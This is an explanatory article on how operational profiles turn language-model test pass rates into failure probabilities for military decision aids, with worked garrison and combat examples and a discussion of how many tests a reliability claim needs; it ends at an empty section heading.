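# Operational input profiles for language-model decision aids in military settings

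## What an operational profile is and why it matters for military language models

An operational profile describes how people will use a piece of software. It lists the kinds of request the software will receive and the probability of each. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, whose practitioners test a program on inputs in the proportions they expect in service and use the number of failures to estimate how often it will fail its users. They have applied this method to telephone exchanges and to software that protects nuclear reactors. Armed forces now use large language models for staff work, but the mix of prompts, documents and sensor reports these models receive in the field is largely unknown.

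A model in this kind of role is usually a decision aid, meaning software that informs a person's decision without making it. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a brigade's intelligence cell has received forty patrol reports between midnight and four in the morning. The duty officer types a question asking what has changed on the northern road since yesterday. The software searches the cell's document store and passes the passages it finds to the model, together with the question and a page of standing instructions. The model writes two paragraphs, which the officer reads before deciding whether to wake the commander.

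### Reliability, demand, failure and judge

Suppose the two paragraphs leave out a report of a damaged bridge. The cell will want to know how often such omissions happen, which is a question about reliability. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This is the standard definition, and it comes from a 1991 American standard.

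The period can be measured in units other than hours. Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of teaching slides built on the work of the Bell Labs engineer John Musa, lists "natural units" such as telephone calls, transactions and queries. For a program that sits idle until someone asks it something, the request is the obvious unit. According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, the first formal definition of reliability for language models came from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define it as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. Under this definition, an aid that fails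 on one request in a hundred has about a 74% chance of getting through a shift of thirty requests without a failure, and about a 13% chance of getting through a week of two hundred.

Reliability engineers call one complete request to a system a demand. It runs from start to result and includes everything the system receives for that request. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of workflows built from several language models, a demand is one complete input to the workflow. For the duty officer, it would include the question, the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and any earlier conversation. If the officer asks a follow-up because the first answer was vague, that could be a second demand or part of the first. Zhao asks assessors to set such boundaries in advance and to decide how to treat requests that the user abandons halfway.

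A demand also includes the exact form of the input. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Nobody can list every input, so assessors sort demands into types, such as routine report summaries, and treat the members of a type as alike. According to *More Agents, More Reliable?*, no demand in a group should be predictably harder than another.

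Definitions of failure differ. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) says a program fails on an input when its output does not meet the specification. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, measures failure against the user's needs. The two definitions nearly coincide for a telephone exchange, but they differ for the intelligence cell, because nobody has written a specification of a good summary of forty patrol reports. The assessor has to work out what the officer needed. Severity matters too, since a failure rate that counts an awkward sentence and a bridge left out of the summary equally is of little use. The cell must also settle beforehand whether it is a failure or good behaviour when the model replies that it cannot find enough information.

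Musa distinguishes a failure from a fault, or bug, which is the defect in the program that causes the failure. One fault can produce thousands of failures or none, depending on how often users trigger it.

The judge, which reliability engineers call the "oracle", is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure. Zhao insists on separating the failure from the judgement, since a judge can miss real failures and reject acceptable answers. He cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that human participants overlooked some of the errors that language models made, particularly on difficult questions. The duty officer is poorly placed to judge the summary. He asked for it because he had not read the forty reports, so he cannot see that it leaves out the bridge.

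### Musa's definition of the profile

The operational profile gives "stated conditions" a usable meaning. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined the profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". He and two co-authors had introduced the concept in a 1987 book. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, recalled that the motive was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect that realism.

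A profile lists the kinds of demand a system receives, with a probability for each. Musa's example for StickyMinds is a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax forwarding made up 17% of the service's operations, so the testers gave it 85 of their 500 test cases. As an invented example, a profile for the intelligence cell might assign 60% to routine report summaries, 25% to questions about a place or a unit, 10% to reconciling contradictory reports, and 5% to everything else. With real probabilities and a failure rate for each type, an assessor could use a weighted average to calculate the chance that the system fails on the next demand from the profile, known as the failure probability per demand.

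### Why the same program fails some users more than others

A conventional program that fails once on a given input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it, but its reliability is still a matter of probability. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that the uncertainty arises because nobody knows which inputs trigger the program's faults or which inputs will come next. Language models add another source of chance because they commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

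An aid's failure rate depends on who uses it, because different users give it different inputs. Suppose two units use the same aid in the same configuration (the exact model version with its instructions, document store, tools, filters and settings). It misreads one in five requests that include a photograph of a handwritten report and handles everything else correctly. A headquarters that includes such photographs in one request out of a hundred will see a failure about once in 500 requests. A unit that works alongside a partner force with paper records might include them in thirty requests out of a hundred, and it will see a failure about once in 17. The two units could therefore report failure rates that differ by a factor of thirty, and both would be correct.

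Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls it a truism that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and argues that "the reliability of a software product" means its reliability in a particular environment.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, studied crash and usage data from more than three million users of Windows Vista and Windows 7. Microsoft had released trial versions of Vista to the public and repaired thousands of problems between one version and the next. Yet the measured frequency of application crashes and hangs rose from the second beta to the release candidate, and again in the final product. The team suspected that a change in the users was the cause. Many people who installed the second beta had barely used it. 18% of the machines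 ran no application other than those that came with Windows, and only 6% ran ten or more. When the team adjusted for the number of applications on each machine and for how long it ran, the anomaly disappeared, and their prediction error fell by up to 38%.

Two measures of use are a crude profile, and other differences between the groups may have played a part. But correcting for those measures removed an apparent decline in quality that would otherwise have misled the people deciding whether to ship. The data also did not represent government users whose policies switch such reporting off, and a military headquarters would probably be among them.

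### Testing to find faults and testing to accept

A tester may run a program to find defects or to estimate how often it will fail in service. Frankl and colleagues call these debug testing and operational testing. Plainer names are fault-finding testing, which uses hard or suspicious cases, and acceptance testing, which uses representative demands to support a claim about failure in use. Zhao compares them to driving practice, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvre that keeps going wrong, and the driving examination, where an examiner follows a set protocol to find out how the learner drives.

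They are kept apart because finding many faults may do almost nothing for reliability. The classic evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, which used errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 (Ladkin 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long, on average, a product would have to run before a given fault appeared. In all nine products, about a third of the faults fell into the rarest class, which appear about once in 60,000 months of use, or 5,000 years (table reprinted by Littlewood). Faults in the most frequent class, which appear about once in 19 months, made up at most 1.1% of the total.

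Zhao illustrates this with figures that do not come from Adams. A fault that strikes once in 5,000 years contributes 0.0002 failures a year, so removing 100 of them lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year. Removing a single fault that strikes every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Adams's table supports a starker version of the point. If every fault in the first of the nine products strikes at the average rate for its class, the class that strikes least often holds 34% of the faults but causes less than 1% of the failures. The two most active classes together hold under 2% of the faults and cause about two thirds of the failures. Ladkin wrongly infers that a third of the faults cause a third of the failures, which the same table rules out.

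Adams's rates also depend on an operational profile, although the table does not show it. "Once in 5,000 years" is an average over how IBM's customers used those products in the late 1970s. A customer who used a product in an unusual way could have hit one of those faults every week.

Fault-finding is still useful. Frankl and colleagues mathematically compared how reliable a program is after each kind of testing, once the testers have repaired everything they found, and constructed cases in which each kind does better. Fault-finding does better when the testers guess well where the faults are, and worse when it turns up trivial problems that users would never have met. Acceptance testing steers repairs towards the failures that users would meet most often, but only if the test inputs resemble use. Unlike acceptance testing, fault-finding cannot by itself support an estimate of the failure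 rate in service, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. An assessor who wants an estimate from those tests has to correct for that choice, which requires the profile.

Published scores for language models mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks. Zhao considers the challenging ones closer to fault-finding than to acceptance testing, but he accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability claim if someone shows that its tasks match the intended use. Without that evidence, a pass rate (the share of test items on which the judge accepted the output) describes only the test set. If a red team makes the intelligence cell's aid fail on 40% of the team's hardest cases, it has found where the aid is weak, but the result does not mean that the duty officer will see four bad answers in ten. A 98% pass rate on well-formatted reports would not predict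 how often the aid will fail on his night shift either.

### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability concerns how often the system does its job, and safety concerns whether it causes intolerable harm. An aid that makes frequent harmless errors can therefore be unreliable but safe, while one that fails only once a year can be reliable but unsafe if that failure causes intolerable harm. Security concerns protection against people who try to make the system fail or leak information. An operational profile helps least with security because, as Zhao observes, attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, and those inputs need not follow the frequencies an assessor measured beforehand.

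### Whether anyone can write the profile down

Musa wrote for StickyMinds that software teams new to the method worry about where the probabilities will come from, though experience suggests that finding them is usually not difficult. He said teams can draw on records from an earlier release or a similar system and on business forecasts, and if they have neither, people can make reasonable estimates. He thought that even a profile with errors in it was far better than none. According to Williams, a profile typically lists between twenty and several hundred operations, and each takes roughly half a staff hour.

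Xue and colleagues found Musa's procedure slow and dependent on experts, and objected that it offers no easy way to check whether people use the product as the profile predicts. Their own product at least logged what its users did, and Musa's call-forwarding service could do only a limited number of things. A language model accepts any text, and Zhao says its profile would have to cover users' intentions, languages, expertise, conversation histories, document types and the state of the retrieval system.

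Armed forces have fielded such models anyway. Can anyone specify the operational profile of a military language model well enough to test against it? If not, what does a pass rate mean?

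## How a profile turns pass rates into a failure probability

A profile enters a reliability estimate as a set of weights. Suppose testers have sorted an aid's demands into types and know how often it fails on each type. The failure probability per demand, P, is then a weighted sum:

P = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

Here n is the number of demand types. For each type, p is its share of use, the probability that the next demand will be of that type, and f is the probability that the system fails on such a demand. The shares add up to one.

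Testers estimate each f from a pass rate. If the judge accepts 96% of the outputs on one type of demand, the estimate of f for that type is 4%, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tests. They cannot estimate the shares this way, because the makers of a test set choose how many items of each type it contains. Testers need information about use to tell whether those proportions resemble the mix of demands the system will receive.

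### The same aid in garrison and in combat

The figures in this example are hypothetical. The intelligence cell's aid handles three types of task: writing routine summaries, answering questions about the cell's archive, and reconciling conflicting reports. The cell uses it first in garrison and then in combat, where conflicting reports are far more common. The table also includes a test with equal numbers of each type.

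| Demand type | Failure probability | Share in garrison | Share in combat | Share in an equal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 1% | 70% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Archive questions | 4% | 25% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Reconciling conflicting reports | 20% | 5% | 40% | 33.3% |
| **All demands** | | **2.7%** | **9.5%** | **8.3%** |

In garrison, the summaries contribute 0.7 percentage points (70% of 1%) to the failure probability per demand, the archive questions 1.0 and the reconciliations 1.0, for a total of 2.7%. In combat, the contributions are 0.3, 1.2 and 8.0, for a total of 9.5%, although the aid is unchanged. If failures are independent, the duty officer's chance of getting through a shift of thirty demands without a failure is 44% in garrison and 5% in combat.

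The sum also shows which repairs would reduce failures most. Reconciliations make up 5% of garrison demands but account for more than a third of garrison failures and 84% of combat failures. If engineers halved the failure probability on reconciliations, the overall failure probability would fall from 2.7% to 2.2% in garrison and from 9.5% to 5.5% in combat.

A headquarters responsible for both units might want one number for the aid. If the two units send equal numbers of demands, the combined failure probability is 6.1%, which neither unit experiences. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) warned in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, that when software responds to human users, testers may sensibly draw up a profile for an "average" user, but there may be no actual user with that profile.

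### The profile inside each type

Zhao writes the formula as a sum over every individual demand the system could receive, without grouping demands into types. Each demand's probability of occurring is multiplied by one if the system fails on it and by zero if it does not. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the one or zero is replaced by the probability that the model fails on that prompt. Zhao counts only dangerous failures because he takes the formula from the standards for safety equipment, but the arithmetic is the same for any class of failure. The cell could therefore run a separate sum for omissions as serious as that of the damaged bridge.

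When assessors use types instead, each type's failure probability is an average over the demands inside it, weighted by how often each demand occurs. Suppose nine in ten of the garrison's archive questions concern places with plenty of records, and the aid fails on 2% of them. The other one in ten concern places with few records, and the aid fails on 22% of those. The overall failure rate for archive questions is then the 4% in the table. In combat the unit moves to unfamiliar ground, and half of its archive questions concern places with few records. The aid now fails on 12% of archive questions, and the combat total rises from 9.5% to 11.9%, even though the assessor predicted the shares of the three types correctly.

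Grouping demands of equal difficulty would avoid this, but difficulty is hard to judge by looking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that writers gave their science questions and how hard 22 language models found them (*New Report*, a summary of a technical report that NIST published in February 2026). An officer who sorts requests by difficulty may be sorting them by how hard they are for officers rather than for the model.

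### What an unweighted score describes

Reporting a 91.7% pass rate from the equal test implicitly assumes a profile, because averaging over all test items weights each type by its share of the items. The corresponding 8.3% failure rate would be correct for a cell that sends the three types in equal numbers. In a published benchmark, the shares usually reflect how many questions of each kind the makers wrote or collected.

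*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a technical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty and widens the margin of error. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

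Neither quantity is the failure probability per demand. The wider population consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and the benchmark's builders decided what those questions were like. A set of exam questions can represent all similar exam questions and still have little in common with the cell's demands.

The statistical model in the NIST work gives a hint of how much the proportions matter. It separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83%, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results varied more from one question to another on the table problems, while on the logic problems the models were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next.

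The same 83% pass rate therefore carries different risks. The failure rate depends heavily on who is asking if failures concentrate on particular questions, as it did with the photographs of handwritten reports. The mix of questions matters less if failures are spread over all of them. Testers cannot distinguish the two cases from a single pass rate, but they can by running each item several times.

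### An experiment with the weights

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* includes an experiment on how a profile turns pass rates into a failure probability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who call their method HIP-LLM, released the paper in 2025 and published the journal version in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2026.

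The study tested four models on four public datasets. For programming, MBPP has basic Python problems and DS-1000 has data-science problems. For reading, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. Each model had one attempt at each task, sent as a separate request with no conversation history.

The team had no record of real use, so they simulated the profile by weighting each dataset by its size, which gave reading 85% of the weight and programming 15%. They say such a profile is unsuitable for real deployments and served to demonstrate the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 45% and 49% on the programming datasets and between 84% and 90% on the reading ones. The plain average of its four scores is 67%, but weighting them by dataset size raises the average to about 81%.

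The team then varied only the weights within the reading tests, giving RACE-H, the harder test, a weight of 10%, then 51.7%, then 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Applying the weights to these published scores lowers its overall success rate from about 87% to 72% and then to 59%, so its failure rate roughly triples. Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the same two tests, falls only from about 89% to 85%.

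The experiment illustrates the formula better than it measures either model, because the profiles were only examples and both models are now old. The 55.2% is also doubtful, because the team elsewhere describe GPT-4o as second best of the four models on RACE-H, but their table of scores puts it last by a wide margin. A model with such a gap would still behave as they describe, whether or not GPT-4o had one.

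HIP-LLM can also estimate success rates for types with few tests. It assumes that types within one domain, such as reading, have related success rates, so results on one type shift the estimate for another. The fewer tests a type has, the more its estimate depends on the other types in its domain. Assessors enter their prior beliefs as ranges, for example a success rate of 80% to 90%, held with about the confidence that 30 to 100 observations would justify. They then receive a range of estimates instead of one figure. The shares can be fixed numbers or, if use is uncertain, probability distributions.

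This borrowing could make the intelligence cell's combat figure too low. A test in garrison proportions would include few reconciliations. If the assessor put all three types in one domain, the method would pull the estimated failure rate for reconciliations down towards the lower rates for summaries and archive questions. The combat figure depends most on the reconciliation rate.

### How errors in the shares carry through

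Any real profile will be wrong to some degree. *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) examines this problem for failure intensity, the number of failures per unit of time. For the failure probability per demand, P, the error follows from the weighted sum. If an assessor overstates one type's share and understates another's by the same amount, the error in P is that amount multiplied by the difference between the two types' failure probabilities.

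In the garrison example, suppose the assessor counted five demands in a hundred as summaries when they were really archive questions. The true failure probability is then 2.85% instead of the estimated 2.7%, which hardly matters. If those five were reconciliations, it is 3.65%, about a third higher than the estimate, even though the assessor's mistake is the same size. Assessors should therefore work first on the shares of the types on which the system fails most, even if those types are rare.

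Musa thought that a profile with errors was far better than none, and the garrison case supports him. An assessor who expects garrison shares but has missed those five reconciliations will estimate 2.7% when the truth is 3.65%. The equal test, which uses no information about the cell, would give 8.3%. But an assessor who applies shares from peacetime logs to a unit in combat will also estimate 2.7%, when the truth is 9.5%. The equal test is much closer for that unit, so the carefully measured profile is worse than none in that case.

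More testing in garrison proportions does not correct this kind of error. Ten thousand such tests would give a very precise estimate of 2.7%, but the unit in combat would still see a failure about once in ten or eleven demands.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a profile error that hardly affects confidence in a failure rate of one in a thousand would seriously undermine a claim of one in a million. If a profile leaves out a demand that arrives once in 100,000 requests and always makes the system fail, an estimated failure probability of one in a thousand should be 1.01 in a thousand, but an estimate of one in a million should be eleven in a million. Language-model aids that fail on several demands in a hundred fail far more often than this, so an assessor who counts all failures can ignore very rare types of demand. Those types matter again if a commander asks for a very low probability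 of one grave kind of error.

There is little evidence on how much profile errors matter in practice, and it is mixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6% and estimated that rate from a limited number of tests. When they weighted the results by dataset size instead of by the true profile, the three conventional estimation methods they compared were off by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, partly because of sampling error. Chen, Mathur and Rego found more cause for concern in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*. They generated random diagrams of the paths through a program, introduced errors into the profile and calculated reliability with four standard models. The error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

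This does not contradict the weighted sum, where the error grows in proportion. Chen and colleagues used models that extrapolate from failures observed while testers are still finding and repairing faults. There, a wrong profile probably distorts the estimate in two ways, since it also influences which faults the testers find. Something similar would happen to a military aid if engineers adjusted its instructions until it did well on a test set in the wrong proportions, then used the same set to estimate its failure rate.

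### Reweighting tests drawn in other proportions

Testers can draw test items in different proportions from those of use, provided they know both sets of proportions. Suppose the cell's testers run 100 items of each type, 300 in all, and the aid fails on 1 summary, 4 archive questions and 20 reconciliations. The raw failure rate is 25 in 300, or 8.3%. To get the garrison figure, they multiply each failure by its item type's share of use in garrison divided by its share of the test, which is 2.1 for summaries, 0.75 for archive questions and 0.15 for reconciliations. The 25 failures then count as 8.1, which gives a rate of 2.7%. With the combat ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, they count as 28.5, which gives 9.5%.

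One set of tests can therefore serve both units. It can also serve the same unit after its work changes, as long as the configuration and the aid's failure rate on each type stay the same. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposes a method of this kind for conventional software, to avoid repeating all the tests when usage changes.

Zhao adds that tests chosen to find faults can still support a reliability estimate if the results are reweighted. In this technique, called importance sampling, testers run more of the cases that are likely to fail and then correct for the imbalance. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tried seven ways of choosing tests for DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The model mislabelled about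 11% of a collection of 50,000 reviews. Random samples of 200 reviews contained about 22 errors on average, also 11%. One method that favoured reviews the model had labelled with low confidence found about 79 errors in 200.

Without correction, those 79 errors would give a failure rate of 39%, more than three times the true one. After correction, the method's estimates were nearly as accurate as those from random sampling, which was among the most accurate methods on this collection, and the method found many more errors to study. However, the team had a known correct label for every review and a confidence score for each answer, which a military assessor would lack.

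Reweighting can also make the estimate depend heavily on a few results when an input type is common in use but scarce in the test set. In the cell's 300 tests, each failure on a summary counts as 2.1 failures in the garrison estimate. If the aid had failed on two summaries instead of one, the estimate would have risen from 2.7% to 3.4%.

Reweighting doesn't work for a type that is missing from the test set, because the weight is the type's share of use divided by its share of the test, which is zero. Suppose that one combat demand in ten includes a photograph of a captured document, that the test set has no such items, and that the other demands follow the combat proportions above. The tested types contribute about 8.6 percentage points to the overall failure probability. The failure probability on photographs is unknown, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, and the overall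 failure probability lies between about 8.6% and 18.6%.

A test can also leave gaps within a type. If every archive question in the test concerned a place with plenty of records, changing the weights will not show how the aid handles places with few. Changing the sampling method would not help either, because anyone who samples from an existing collection, as Asgari and colleagues did, can only select inputs already in it. A method like HIP-LLM would still produce an estimate for an untested type, such as photographs, by using results from neighbouring types. That estimate would depend on the assumption that the types resemble each other, which the assessor would need to check by running the aid on some photographs.

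## How many tests a failure claim needs

Suppose the intelligence cell knows its profile exactly. Its testers draw 300 demands at random in those proportions and run each one once on the configuration in use, and a judge who makes no mistakes scores the results. The aid passes all 300. The testers still cannot say that it never fails, because an aid that fails on average once in 500 demands would pass all 300 more than half the time. They can only calculate how high the failure probability could be before 300 passes in a row became unlikely.

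### Tests with no failures

If the aid fails on each demand with probability p, and one demand has no bearing on the next, it passes a single demand with probability 1 − p and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers treat a result as implausible if it would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If more than a few dozen tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, where n is the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

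Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were 1% or more, a test of 300 demands would produce no failures at most about 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the aid's failure probability is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

A system with a 0.1% chance of failing on each demand has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of handling 1,000 demands without a failure. A cell that sends 200 demands a week would therefore probably see a failure within five weeks, and a hundred such cells would together see about twenty failures a week.

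Clean results are also easy to get. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, and a clean result on the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, supports 0.14%. None of the eight sets is large enough to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

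The bound applies to the whole profile, and the same test supports only a much weaker one for any single demand type. In garrison, reconciling conflicting reports makes up 5% of the cell's demands, so a random test of 300 will include about 15 reconciliations. If the aid passes them all, its failure probability on that type could still be as high as 18%. For a unit in combat, where reconciliations make up 40% of demands, the aid could then fail on 7% of all demands from this type alone. To support "below 1%" for reconciliations, the testers would need about 300 without a failure. Getting that many at random would take about 6,000 garrison demands, so it makes more sense to test the type separately.

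### When a failure turns up

An aid that fails once in 300 tests may still meet a 1% failure target, but the testers will need more tests to show that it does. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control policies learned by trial and error, reports that showing a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. For a failure probability below 1% at 95% confidence, the same calculation gives 299, 473, 628 and 773 runs.

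Testers have to choose the total number of tests beforehand. If they plan 299 tests but extend to 473 after seeing one failure, an aid with a true failure probability of exactly 1% has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever the testers stop, though it requires modestly more tests.

If engineers respond to a failure by rewriting the aid's standing instructions, the earlier passes came from a different configuration, so the count of passes starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so confidence in a repair has to come from a long run without failures.

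They also used failure data from a command and control system to show how slowly testing and repair improve reliability. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be fixed first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

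### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini focused mainly on much stricter requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for systems on civil airliners. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with such a system would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

Their argument starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing. Roughly the same formula holds when demands are counted instead of time. After 300 clean tests, the cell's aid has about a 60% chance of handling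 the next week's 200 demands without a failure, and after 3,000 it has about a 94% chance.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from conventional statistics. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy on test would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years.

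An observer with good reason to trust the program before testing it needs less testing, so Littlewood and Strigini looked at where such trust could come from. One source is a development method that has worked before. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds the next time is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Another source is proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

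Redundancy could make failures much rarer if programs failed independently, but Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume they do. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two of them would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so the failure of one version makes the failure of another more likely. The cell would face the same difficulty if it used a second language model to check the first, because a garbled patrol report could mislead both.

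Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence would help only a little. They preferred to design the surroundings so that the program doesn't need to be extremely reliable, and cited British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting even that figure would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the later international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

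*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a way to reduce the testing needed for conventional programs. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the profile, testers have to examine only the remainder. They could then support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion with about three million failure-free runs on that part, instead of three billion on the whole profile. The method assumes a known input distribution, because without one testers couldn't establish that the remainder is a thousandth of the profile.

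Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their argument, and a decision aid seems to fit it. A system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly can get through years of use in a short test. The cell sends 200 demands a week, and a computer could run 30,000 in days. But they added that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct. Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes to check a summary against forty patrol reports. Checking 300 tests then takes 100 hours, checking 3,000 takes about half a working year, and checking 30,000 takes about five working years.

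### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Testers can save effort by writing fewer scenarios and running each one many times. The repeats carry some information because a language model's answers vary, but less than the same number of new scenarios would. If an ambiguous place name in a scenario causes an error on one run, it will probably cause one again on the next.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the aid fails on 2% of runs overall and the correlation is 0.5. Once it has failed on a scenario, the chance that it fails on the next run of that scenario is 51%. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent tests that would carry as much information, is

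effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)

With 100 scenarios run 30 times each, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 194 independent tests. The table shows other ways to allocate 3,000 runs at the same correlation. The last column gives the approximate bound if every run passes.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Bound for a clean test |
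|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Running each of the 100 scenarios 1,000 times would raise the effective sample size only from 194 to 200.

Testers cannot tell from a test with no failures whether failures cluster, so they have to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume a value. The cautious choice is a correlation of 1, which counts each scenario once and gives a bound of 3%. Scenarios can also depend on one another. Zhao's examples include requests that share a user, an incident or a snapshot of the document store, and 3,000 questions from a single exercise might share all of these.

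*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows what repeated runs can add. Broadwater tested four models, all now old, on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public benchmark of harmful requests, taking five from each of 18 risk categories. Each prompt was run three times, as a benchmark might do, and then up to 100 times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model's choice of words is least random. Another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a failure if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it did not clearly refuse a harmful request.

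GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored almost the same on the short test, at 0.989 and 0.978. In the long test, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 7.8% of runs and Gemma on 19.5%. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that did no direct harm but did not explicitly refuse, while most of GPT-OSS-20B's were gibberish. If only harmful answers count as failures, the rates are 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma.

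Broadwater concludes that the short test hid the difference, but repetition alone cannot explain this. Running a prompt more often makes its average score more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. On the short test's scoring scale, the long-test results are about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma. The short test's averages, each from 270 answers, were 0.989 and 0.978, and chance is unlikely to have raised them that much. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring.

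The better evidence for repetition comes from individual prompts. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the long test than in the short one. This is expected, because a prompt that fails 2% of the time will pass all three runs 94% of the time, but will pass all 100 runs only 13% of the time. Repetition is therefore a good way to find prompts on which a model fails occasionally.

Broadwater treats the runs of 90 prompts as independent, calls this an approximation, and multiplies the failure rates by 100,000 to get 7,821 expected failures for GPT-OSS-20B and 19,504 for Gemma. But the 90 prompts are not an operational profile, and the figures apply only to users who send nothing but harmful requests, spread evenly over 18 categories. Two of the categories are "military and warfare" and "weapon usage and development", where a staff officer with a legitimate question about an enemy weapon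 might count a refusal as a failure.

### Estimating rare failures

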